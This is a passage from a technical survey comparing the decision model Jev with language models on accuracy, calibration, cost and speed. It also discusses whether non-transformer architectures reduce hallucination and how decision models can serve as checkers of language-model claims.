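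Qwen didn't have this fault. Only 16% of its probabilities were at the extremes. It was better calibrated than Jev on the four tasks that involved comparing two texts, and worse on three of the four that involved labelling a single text. So Qwen, an open language model of moderate size with no reported special training for calibration, was about as well calibrated as Jev overall.

Even Luna's disadvantage depended on the method. On pairs of survey answers, averaging over both orders brought its ECE to 0.114, close to Jev's 0.109, while Qwen's was 0.049. When Luna wrote out its probabilities for the terrorist attacks, they were better calibrated than Jev's.

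Jev did not come close to TypeSafe's headline figure of 445 times cheaper. At OpenAI's batch prices, for work that can wait up to a day, Luna cost less than Jev on six of the seven studies and 3% more on the seventh. At standard prices, for immediate answers, Jev was cheaper on six of the seven. Almeida's price argument depends on output tokens being expensive, but Luna wrote only about four per answer. Jev's output is free, but the question and every option are billed as input, and Jev used 1.2 to 3.3 times as many billed input tokens as Luna.

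Jev was faster than both Luna and Qwen. When the researchers sent one request at a time, Jev took 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision, compared with 0.75 to 1.04 for Luna and 0.39 to 0.87 for Qwen, which they used through an outside provider. Denney and DiGiuseppe conclude that Jev offers little to researchers who don't need speed, except probabilities that are easy to read.

### Turning language models into decision models

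*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) starts from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model with about 4 billion parameters. The method numbers the options in square brackets, begins the model's reply with "Best answer: [", and calculates how likely the model is to continue with each number and a closing bracket. For option 12, it multiplies the probabilities of "1", then "2", then "]". The closing bracket distinguishes option 1 from option 12, so the list can have far more than the 26 options that single-letter labels would allow.

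With no extra training, the model answered 81.4% of 231 public questions from the decision-model benchmark JevBench correctly, both when Li and Wagle used the probability readout and when they let it write its answer as text. This is perhaps the most direct test of whether returning probabilities prevents errors, because everything else stayed the same. The readout saved time and gave the user probabilities, but it did not reduce the number of mistakes.

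Extra training helped only if it suited the task. Li and Wagle used LoRA, a cheap method that adds small trainable parts to a model and leaves its original weights alone, and accuracy rose to 84.0%. Retraining all the weights on the same data lowered it to 80.1%. Retraining only on requests to be routed lowered it to 74.9%, and the model began to say "yes" too often. Reasoning made a much larger difference than any of this:

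| System | Extra training | Share of the 231 questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | LoRA | 84.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | Secret | 86.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 91.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | LoRA | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning for up to 4,096 tokens | None | 94.8% |

The figures for Jev and Gemma come from Geuter and colleagues, who used a letter readout. The untrained Gemma beat Jev by 12 questions, so the ranking is uncertain. On a larger set of 2,352 questions that the researchers wrote or collected themselves, the two had nearly equal combined scores, 79.6 for Gemma and 80.1 for Jev. LoRA training raised Gemma's score to 89.0, but the researchers had used this set to choose some of their training settings, which favours their own models. On seven public datasets that they hadn't used this way, average accuracy was 88.4% for the untrained Gemma, 88.2% for the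 trained one and 88.0% for Jev.

In their experiments, training a new output stage while leaving the rest of the network unchanged brought no improvement, and nearly all the gain came from adapting the network itself. Letting every token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, as in BERT, made almost no difference to Gemma. The software for the released models moves any yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. This could mislead users, because a coin toss then looks the same as a fairly confident answer.

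*AnyJev*'s corrections for letters and positions did not measurably change accuracy on the public JevBench questions, which have few options. On the test of 46,320 decisions, an untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.0% at best, while Nimble, a trained decision model of the same size, scored 70.6%, so training can improve accuracy. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* uses the untrained readout as the baseline for measuring that improvement.

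Other open models have matched Jev on particular jobs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used decision models to judge AI-written answers in 4,850 public test cases. Jev was right 88.3% of the time, and six open models scored within sampling error of that, the best at 89.0%. Every open model tested returned a valid verdict for all 7,022 requests, so Jev's guarantee of valid output isn't unusual either.

### How often do current language models make things up?

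Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests language models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without multiple-choice options. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result, answering 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it answered about 12% incorrectly. It declined or partially answered the remaining 9% or so.

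The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is a different figure. It is the share of wrong answers among only those questions that the model didn't get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

For Fable 5.2, the rounded figures imply a rate of roughly 12/21, or 57%. The lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. The next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. A model that knew nothing and declined 92% of the questions would also have a rate of 8%. A low rate is therefore evidence that a model declines when it doesn't know, but is little evidence of how much it knows. OpenAI, as described earlier, counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would give Fable 5.2 a rate of 12%.

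Nobody can fairly compare these figures with Jev's accuracy on fixed options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of questions, and guesses at random or declines when it doesn't know:

| Form of the test | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four listed options, guesses | 70% | 30% |
| No options, guesses | 60% | 40% |
| No options, declines | 60% | 0% |

The model knows the same amount in every row, but its error rate ranges from 0% to 40%. A list of options makes a guess more likely to be right, and it also lets a model recognize an answer it couldn't have recalled. Turning the open questions into multiple-choice ones for Jev wouldn't solve the problem, because the result would depend on how plausible the wrong options were.

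The tests also measure different abilities. *AA-Omniscience* tests a model's recall of facts, whereas users usually ask a decision model about text they supply. A support desk choosing between Jev and Fable 5.2 should test both on the same tickets, with the same list of teams to choose from.

### What remains distinctive about Jev

Other models haven't matched Jev's speed on long inputs. Duan and colleagues found that Jev answered in under a second on average at every length they tried, up to 16,000 tokens, including network delay. The open models they ran on their own hardware were faster than Jev on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, but those with 27 billion parameters became slower than Jev at about 2,000 tokens and took several seconds on the longest texts. Better hardware would narrow this gap.

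Making each decision faster doesn't always make the whole program faster. When Duan and colleagues used Jev to choose each step for an AI agent serving shop and airline customers, the median time per case fell from 267 to 161 seconds. But the share of cases completed successfully also fell, from 77.6% to 66.1%, and the slowest cases took longer than before because wrong steps led to repeated attempts.

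Jev also seems strong on general knowledge for such a cheap model. On six benchmarks that mostly test general knowledge, Geuter and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 92.9% for Jev and 89.5% for their trained Gemma. Much of the gap came from two old public tests, MMLU and WinoGrande, and a harder version of MMLU. Deußer and colleagues suspect that Jev was trained on MMLU's questions, so its real lead may be smaller. Duan and colleagues found that the best decision model was three to six points less accurate than the best language model in medicine, finance and law.

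Jev's most dependable advantage is convenience. It returns a probability for each of up to 255 options, and the user doesn't have to run a model, map tokens to answers or fit a temperature. Its price is close to the $0.046 per million tokens that Li and Wagle estimate for running a 4-billion-parameter model, and it was more accurate than their untrained model. TypeSafe is no longer the only company offering this convenience, since OpenAI, AWS and Cloudflare now sell decision models too.

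None of these advantages requires a new architecture, since ordinary transformers can match Jev's accuracy and calibration on most of the tasks in these studies. A new architecture might still let TypeSafe get the same results from a smaller or cheaper network. Denney and DiGiuseppe examined nearly 500,000 of Jev's responses and found nothing that a language model with restricted output couldn't have produced. They suggest also checking whether Jev's token counts exactly match those of a known family of language models, and whether Jev disagrees with other models on the same inputs as one particular language model does. They didn't carry out either check, but a match on either would suggest that Jev was built from a language model or trained on the output of one.

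## Do models that are not transformers make fewer things up?

Tests of Jev can't settle this question, because Jev may well be a transformer. Other developers have openly replaced the transformer, or changed something people often confuse with it, such as the order in which a model writes tokens. A new design can reduce hallucination only by removing one of its causes. A model may state a falsehood because it never learned the fact, because training taught it to answer instead of declining, or because it lost track of the text it was given. People who promote new designs usually say instead that language models make things up because they write one token at a time and can't take back a mistake.

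### Recurrent and state-space models

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size at each step. Mamba, the best-known recent example, belongs to a family of recurrent networks called state-space models. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, give the basic form of the update:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t \qquad\qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

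Here $x_t$ is the list of numbers for the current token, $h_t$ is the memory and $y_t$ is the output. The model learns $A$, $B$ and $C$ during training. If the memory is a single number and $A$ is 0.9, a token's contribution shrinks by a tenth at every step, and only 0.5% of it is left after 50 more tokens. In Mamba the update also depends on the current token, so the model can learn to keep a name in memory and ignore filler.

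Mamba has to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, which *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes as a "hard informational bottleneck". A transformer can return to any earlier token, but this increases the computation needed to process long texts.

The AI company Pathway also uses a recurrent memory. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes its brain-inspired network, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and reports that it performs about as well as a transformer. Pathway's next model reasons in lists of numbers instead of written steps. According to *BDH-CQ* (2026), it solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles within two attempts, at $0.0007 per puzzle. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading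 OpenAI model. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, said the company wanted to overcome bottlenecks in memory, reasoning and continual learning. These results don't show whether Pathway's models hallucinate less than transformers.

Recurrent language models learn to predict the next token, as transformers do, so Kalai and colleagues' reasons for expecting falsehoods apply to them too. The closest test of this is *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026), which compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The researchers asked the largest pair, with 2.8 billion parameters each, 200 questions from SimpleQA. Both models got 3 right and gave false answers to the same 182 questions. The result gives no sign that removing attention helps a model recall facts,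 though with scores this low a difference would be hard to see.

Huang and colleagues compared many more models on 20 hallucination tasks and found no overall winner. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the recurrent model FalconMamba scored 0.7 out of 100, while Falcon, a transformer of similar size, scored 17.5. But FalconMamba had the higher average across all the tests of factual recall (39.9 against 33.0), so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain its low PopQA score. The two models were also trained on different data.

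### Following the text or resisting it

Mamba repeated false statements from its prompt less often than Pythia did. Sadi and colleagues planted a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among unrelated true ones and then asked about it. With 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 trials and Mamba in 566. With 1.4 billion, Pythia repeated it in 648 and Mamba in 186. When Mamba didn't repeat the falsehood, it mostly gave the true answer from its training.

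Mamba's answer was true, but it contradicted the source, and the prompt had asked for answers based only on the text. The answer was therefore a faithfulness hallucination but not a factuality one, so whether it counts as less hallucination depends on the definition. This behavior would be useful in a system that reads unreliable web pages, but harmful at a support desk, where the ticket is often the only evidence of what happened to the customer.

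Mamba may also resist planted falsehoods partly because it fails to retain them. It can pick up planted facts from a text, since it repeated them when it had not learned an answer in training. But with longer texts, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba repeated the falsehood less often (76% of the time, down from 94%), while Pythia's rate hardly changed.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested forgetting directly. He trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent model, with up to 8 billion parameters, from scratch on the same text. In each test, the model was given five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia passages, and then had to give the first person's year. Without the unrelated passages, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed above 97%, while the best recurrent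 model of that size fell to 68%. With 4,000 tokens, the better transformer got 95% and the best recurrent model 50%.

A wrong birth year in this test contradicts the source, so it would count as an intrinsic hallucination. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem. One recurrent model scored 67.9 on them and a transformer 67.1, but when the test included 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the recurrent model found the birth year 68% of the time and the transformer 98%. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge stored during training, which recurrent models retain well. A simpler search test, in which the model had to find one conspicuous artificial sentence, also missed most of the difference.

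Allen-Zhu thinks a recurrent model's memory is probably large enough for five names and years. The difficulty is that the model must learn what to keep before it receives the question. Decision models that reuse one state for several questions also read the state first. If such a model used a recurrent network, it would have to compress a customer's whole history before receiving any question about it.

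Huang and colleagues found one case in which a recurrent model followed its input better than a transformer. When asked to finish a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, the recurrent FalconMamba scored 58.8 and the transformer Falcon scored 38.9. Sadi and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, which may be because their planted falsehood could be many lines back, while the proverb instruction was short and recent. Huang and colleagues also saw no such advantage in the original Mamba models, which Sadi and colleagues used.

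To control for training data, Huang and colleagues modified LLaMA3-8B, an ordinary transformer. In one version they replaced half the attention layers with Mamba layers and trained those. In another they reset the same number of attention layers and retrained them. The Mamba version scored 34.3 on faithfulness and the other 30.3, where higher is better. This advantage disappeared after both were trained further to follow instructions, the stage closest to a finished product, when the scores were 34.5 and 34.8. Factuality was nearly equal before the instruction training (39.1 and 39.0) and slightly lower for the Mamba version afterwards.

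### Text written by diffusion

A diffusion language model can write words out of order. In the most common version, the text starts as a row of blanks. The network predicts all the blanks at once, the software keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and the network predicts the rest again. When one such model, Dream-7B, wrote about the Teton Range, it filled in "Park" near the end of a sentence while the words before it were still blank.

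Stefano Ermon is chief executive of Inception, which sells diffusion language models. He claims in *Introducing Mercury, the World’s First Commercial-Scale Diffusion Large Language Model* that such models "can correct mistakes and hallucinations" because they continually refine their output. He also says that Mercury's network is a transformer. Diffusion changes how a model generates text, and a developer can adopt it without changing the architecture.

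*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compares two diffusion models with similar models that write from left to right. It uses versions without chat training and asks them first about facts in Wikipedia, then about medicines and species that don't exist.

| Model | Order of writing | False, among answers given | Treated an invented name as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 85.9% | 73.4% |
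| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 98.5% |

The comparison between Dream and Qwen is more informative because Dream started with Qwen's trained weights, and therefore its knowledge, although the training that turned Qwen into a diffusion model may have damaged some of that knowledge. All the error rates are far higher than those of current chatbots because these are small models without chat training.

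The diffusion models didn't correct their mistakes because they couldn't change a word once they had filled it in. After an early error, the model had to fit the rest of the text around it. This also caused strange failures, such as when one model, asked for the common name of a mushroom, answered and then began explaining how to find the area of a triangle. Guo and Tan suggest that the model had already filled in a stray word from mathematics or programming further along, and then wrote text that led up to it. Newer designs can revise words they have already filled in, but Guo and Tan didn't test those.

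Results for chat-trained diffusion models are mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini treated only 39% of invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the left-to-right model its developers started from. But almost half of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals used the same phrase ("As of now, there is no..."), so it may simply have learned to refuse more often. On questions about real facts, 90% of its answers were false, compared with 91% for Ling-mini-2.0.

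### Would it help to take mistakes back?

Other companies make a similar argument about early mistakes. Logical Intelligence's *George Washington, Carb Loading, and the Future of AI* (2026) imagines a language model writing in a school essay that Washington served in government until the War of 1812. He died in 1799, but the model builds on the error until the whole timeline is wrong.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long made a mathematical version of this argument in his lectures. If each token has a probability $e$ of leading the answer astray, and the model can never recover, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct is

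$$(1-e)^n$$

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair one. Under those assumptions, a 100-token answer with an error rate of 1% per token stays correct only 37% of the time. But in Li and Wagle's tests, described earlier, a small Qwen model was much more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. If LeCun's assumptions held, the extra writing should have made its answers worse.

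Sadi and colleagues tested whether correcting a chat model's first mistake reduces further errors. They collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built on it. They then replaced that fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, substituting a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much. When the researchers asked for each fact on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right.

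The starting figure was high partly because the researchers had selected answers that built on an error, so rewriting them would probably have helped somewhat in any case. More importantly, the models almost never knew the right answer, so even a model that could revise its text freely would have had nothing better to replace the mistake with. Revision should help more when the model knows enough to recognize its error, which was rarely the case with the obscure questions in this test.

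### Energy-based models

An energy-based model gives a whole candidate answer a single number, its energy, which is low if the answer fits the question and high if it doesn't. To turn energies into probabilities, Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, use the standard formula

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}$$

where $E(x)$ is the energy of answer $x$, and $Z$ adds up the same quantity for every possible answer. (For answers that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) Suppose that three answers have energies of 1, 2 and 3. The values of $e^{-E}$ are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so $Z$ is 0.55 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If there is also a fourth answer, with an energy of 0, $Z$ rises to 1.55 and the first answer's probability drops to 0.24, although its own energy is still 1. An energy therefore becomes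 a probability only after the model has taken every alternative into account.

Converting energies into probabilities that add up to 1 is easy for a short list of options. The calculation is the same as the softmax in a decision model, with each score equal to minus the energy. It is infeasible for free text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) explains that ordinary language models avoid this problem by making the probabilities add up to 1 at each token, which guarantees that they also do so for whole texts.

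An energy-based model can still look for the answer with the lowest energy, because that doesn't require $Z$. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that starts from a random prediction and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the energy. The paper reports that this model improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer as data, parameters or computing power increased. The model is a transformer, so this approach doesn't require a different architecture either.

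Logical Intelligence sells an energy-based model called Kona. In *Kona 1.0*, the company advertises it with the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability" and says that it enforces constraints instead of predicting likely outcomes. The company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* adds that the model can also score partial solutions to find the step that went wrong.

The company's main evidence is a Sudoku demonstration. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in 0.3 seconds on average, while leading language models solved 2% overall and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%. The comparison was not controlled, because Kona had learned the constraints of Sudoku, while the language models had no special training for it and weren't allowed to run code, so they couldn't solve the puzzles with a program.

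Sudoku also differs from factual questions because its rules fully determine whether an answer is correct. No such rules determine the birthday of someone who never appeared in the training data. If the model has learned nothing about this person, it should assign about the same energy to all 365 dates. Normalizing these energies would give each date a probability of about 0.003, which a program could treat as "I don't know". A search for the lowest energy would instead return one arbitrary date, which is a confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

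Energy-based models are most promising where someone can write down what makes an answer valid. Logical Intelligence, which says its work is "still early", is starting with software that must provably meet a specification. A reliable check would remove a class of errors from such software, provided the specification itself is right.

### Predicting meanings instead of words

LeCun chairs Logical Intelligence's research board and also founded AMI Labs, according to Business Today's *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board* (2026). AMI Labs builds "world models", which are meant to understand and navigate physical surroundings. For these, LeCun prefers a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image, and a JEPA learns to predict embeddings instead of words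 or pixels.

Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025) built a version, *VL-JEPA*, that answers questions about images and videos. One network turns the image or video into embeddings, and a second uses them and the question to predict the embedding of the answer. If the question is what happens when someone flips a light switch, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both good answers. They share no words, so a language model has to learn them separately, but their embeddings can be close together. A small decoder turns the prediction into words only when the user needs them.

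Chen and colleagues compared VL-JEPA with a model that writes tokens, using the same training data and the same network for processing video. VL-JEPA was better at describing and classifying videos, with about half as many trainable parameters, but the comparison didn't measure hallucination. The finished model did about as well as InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, two established models that write tokens, on POPE and POPEv2, which test for object hallucination using questions about whether particular objects are in a picture.

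VL-JEPA chooses among listed answers by picking the one whose embedding is closest to the embedding it predicts. Some answer is always the closest, even if none is right, so the model has the same weakness as a decision model without a "none of these" option. Its main parts are also transformers, including eight layers from a Llama language model.

### Models that state their assumptions

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each. The tables come from experts or data, and the network uses the rules of probability to calculate answers from them. A person can inspect every assumption in a Bayesian network, unlike in a neural network, and a small one can calculate its answers exactly.

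Consider a network for tickets about failed payouts, with invented numbers. It allows two causes, wrong bank details and an expired identity check. Each cause has a different chance of producing the two things in the customer's ticket, three failures in one week and a quoted error code. If the two are independent once the cause is known, the calculation is a simple multiplication:

| Cause | Probability before reading | Chance of three failures | Chance of error code | Product | Probability after reading |
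|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bank details (billing) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0032 | 0.97 |
| Expired identity check (account) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.0033. The network assigns billing a probability of 0.97 for this ticket. The arithmetic is exact and involves no sampling or invented text.

But suppose a software bug caused the failures. Adding this cause to the network with a starting probability of 0.05 reduces the other two to 0.76 and 0.19. A bug produces three failures with probability 0.8 and an error code with probability 0.9, so its product is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036. The probability of a bug is now 0.92, and the probability of wrong bank details falls to 0.08. The first network gave a wrong cause a high probability because it had to divide all its probability between two causes, neither of which was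 the true one.

The total of the products is the probability of this evidence under the network, which the final probabilities don't show. It rises from 0.0033 to 0.039 when the bug is included. A low total can be a warning that a cause is missing, but it can also mean that something unusual happened. In practice, someone has to think of the missing cause before they can compare the totals with and without it.

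Active inference builds on models of this kind. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it as a theory of the brain, and the company Verses applies it to AI. The system holds beliefs $q$ about hidden causes $s$, and adjusts them to reduce a quantity called free energy:

$$F = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\bigr) - \ln p(o)$$

The first term measures how far the beliefs are from the exact answer given the observations $o$. It is 0 in the payout example because the calculation there is exact. The second term, the warning just described, is 5.7 for the network with two causes and 3.2 for the one with three. Minimising free energy therefore selects the better model, but again only if that model is among those the system compares.

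Active inference also favors actions that are expected to provide information, such as asking whether other customers have the same problem. This could prevent a model from guessing when it is uncertain. It would do little in the payout example, because the network already assigns a 97% probability to one cause, so the expected information from asking is close to zero.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has a more ambitious proposal, which he and his colleagues published in 2025 under the name "Scientist AI". Their system would generate many theories that could explain its data, and answer a question by averaging over them:

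$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{T} P(\text{answer} \mid T)\,P(T \mid \text{data})$$

Suppose many web pages call Sydney the capital of Australia. A language model learns that "Sydney" is a likely next word because its training rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. A Scientist AI would look for theories that explain the pages and weight each theory $T$ by its probability given the data. One good explanation is that people confuse the largest city with the capital.

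Bengio's proposal concerns what a model should learn to estimate, so the network could still be a transformer. It addresses two known causes of hallucination: models imitate false text, and they don't state their uncertainty. But no computer can add up every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and it might be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, as the models that Yax and colleagues trained were. The true theory could also be missing, as the bug was from the payout network. None of the cross-architecture studies described above tested a Bayesian network, an active-inference system or a Scientist AI, so the case that they reduce hallucination is theoretical.

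### Which changes address a cause of hallucination

| Change | Known cause it could address | Can the network still be a transformer? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory instead of attention | None, and it makes losing track of a long text more likely | No, except in hybrids |
| Writing by diffusion | Being stuck with an early error, if the model can reopen words | Yes |
| Searching for the lowest energy | Breaking rules that someone has written down | Yes |
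| Predicting embeddings | None directly | Yes |
| A Bayesian network or active inference | Hidden uncertainty, among the causes in the model | Usually not a neural network of this kind |
| Training to estimate what is true | Imitating false text and hiding uncertainty | Yes |

Replacing attention most clearly makes a neural network "not a transformer", but the controlled studies give no reason to expect that doing so reduces invented facts. Changing the training target and adding checks on the answer are more promising, and developers can do both with a transformer. If a fact is missing from both the training data and the input, no design in the table can supply it, and at most the model can detect the gap and decline to answer.

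## Can a decision model catch the hallucinations of a language model?

A decision model can't write a summary or a reply to a customer, so programs that need text will mostly keep using a language model. Language models add unsupported statements even when given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard for summarizing a supplied text, on which the latest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. A decision model could check a language model's statements before anyone relies on them.

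Suppose a language model summarizes the payout ticket as "Three payouts failed this week, and the contractors in Lisbon need their money by Friday." A program, often another language model, splits this into three claims: three payouts failed this week, the contractors need their money by Friday, and the contractors are in Lisbon. It then sends Jev the ticket as the state, with a Noul question for each claim on whether the ticket supports it. Jev might give the first two claims probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95 and the third 0.04 (invented figures). Ordinary code accepts claims above one threshold, rejects those below another, and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model.

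### How many errors a check removes

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 claims, of which the source doesn't support 100. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and passes 77% of the sound ones:

| | Unsupported | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 100 | 900 |
| Rejected | 80 | 207 |
| Passed | 20 | 693 |

The unsupported share falls from 10% to 20/713, or about 2.8%. In general, if a share $u$ of the claims is unsupported, and the checker catches a share $c$ of those and passes a share $s$ of the sound ones, the unsupported share of what remains is

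$$r = \frac{u(1-c)}{u(1-c) + (1-u)s}$$

The checker also rejects 207 sound claims, which make up 72% of everything it rejects. This share rises as the language model makes fewer unsupported claims. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the checker would reject 8 of them and about 228 sound ones. Longer answers are also more likely to have a sound claim rejected. If the checker's errors are independent, it will accept every claim in an answer with ten sound claims only 7% of the time.

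A program that deletes rejected claims therefore loses nearly a quarter of the true content. It could ask the language model to rewrite them instead, but each rewrite gives an unsupported claim another chance to pass the checker. If such a claim passes 20% of the time, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, here (80% + 77%)/2 = 78.5%. A coin toss scores 50%. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on LLM-AggreFact, the standard public benchmark for this job, and measured a balanced accuracy of 78.6%. The checker in the example is therefore about as good as Jev, although Jev's own two rates can differ from 80% and 77%.

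### How current checkers compare

LLM-AggreFact contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, with human judgements of whether a document supports each claim. A model's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the 11 datasets. According to Hobbs and Hinson, decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard by mid-November 2026, with scores from 78.5% to 79.5%. Jev scored 78.7%.

Developers have also trained small models solely to check claims. *FaithLens* (2025) describes two of them, MiniCheck and FactCG. MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples created with the help of a larger language model. FactCG has only 435 million parameters. Decision models now have the six highest averages, but FactCG still had the best published score on one dataset of news summaries, with 70.1% against Jev's 67.2%.

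Language models can also catch hallucinations without a decision model. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B scored 76.9% and 75.6% on LLM-AggreFact with a simple option readout. Jev's probabilities were better calibrated on that benchmark, with an expected calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.202 for Qwen and 0.156 for Gemma.

Differences of a point or less mean little. Hobbs and Hinson calculated a 95% confidence interval about two points wide for their checker. Some of the labels are also wrong. *FaithLens* cites research that found 9.1% of examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled in LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark. Label errors also lowered Jev's score on HaluEval, a test in which models judge short answers against supplied evidence. When *JEV-as-a-Judge* corrected disputed labels in a sample of 240 answers, Jev was right on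 95.8% and GPT-6 on 98.3%.

A checker's accuracy depends much more on the kind of text than on which of the leading checkers is used. Jev's balanced accuracy ranged from 90.6% on one LLM-AggreFact dataset to 59.8% on ExpertQA, where every leading system scores poorly. A checker that caught 60% of unsupported claims and passed 60% of sound ones would reduce the unsupported share only from 10% to 6.9%, and would reject 360 of 900 sound claims. The accuracy of specialised checkers also varies with the kind of text. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, tested a small version of MiniCheck on three kinds of text. Its score for telling supported from unsupported text, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.95 on answers to questions but only 0.71 and 0.72 on the other two.

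### The same score with different errors

Balanced accuracy doesn't determine how many errors reach the reader. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* tested models on RAGTruth, a set of AI-written answers and summaries in which people had marked statements that the source contradicted or didn't support. Three of the models had nearly equal balanced accuracy. The last two columns of the table apply their rates to 1,000 texts, 100 of them with unsupported content:

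| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported caught | Sound passed | Unsupported share afterwards | Sound texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | 82.7% | 68.5% | 96.8% | 3.5% | 29 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 2.6% | 130 |
| GPT-6 Sol (a language model) | 82.7% | 94.1% | 71.2% | 0.9% | 259 |

A hospital might accept GPT-6 Sol's 259 false alarms to get the lowest error rate, while a news site with few editors might prefer the Decider. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

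All of these tests supplied a source. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested Jev without one, on general chatbot replies, half of which contained hallucinations. Jev agreed with the human labels on only 53.5% of the replies, although it gave its answers an average probability of 0.91. GPT-5.4 did little better, at 56.0%. Jev is also weak at finding contradictions within a text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Jev missed 49% of the documents that contradicted themselves and 81% of the contradictory chains of reasoning.

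### Passing doubtful claims to a second judge

Jev's probabilities help identify the claims it can safely decide. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 198 of them unsupported. Jev wrongly passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims overall, but only 2.1% of the unsupported claims among the 35% of claims on which it was most confident.

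Users have to find the right threshold on their own task. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on questions about what people in stories and conversations know, believe or feel. On two of the benchmarks, Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9 to about 47% of its answers. Of those answers, 1.8% were wrong on one benchmark and 34.9% on the other.

Do Rosario and Atef then escalated the claims on which Jev was unsure to GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI language model:

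| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | \$0.05 |
| Jev, then Astra when unsure | 74.1% | 19.2% | \$2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | \$8.93 |

The sample is too small to distinguish the three balanced accuracies. Escalation cost a third as much as using Astra alone, but it let more unsupported claims through. Escalating randomly chosen claims cost about the same as escalation and gave a similar balanced accuracy.

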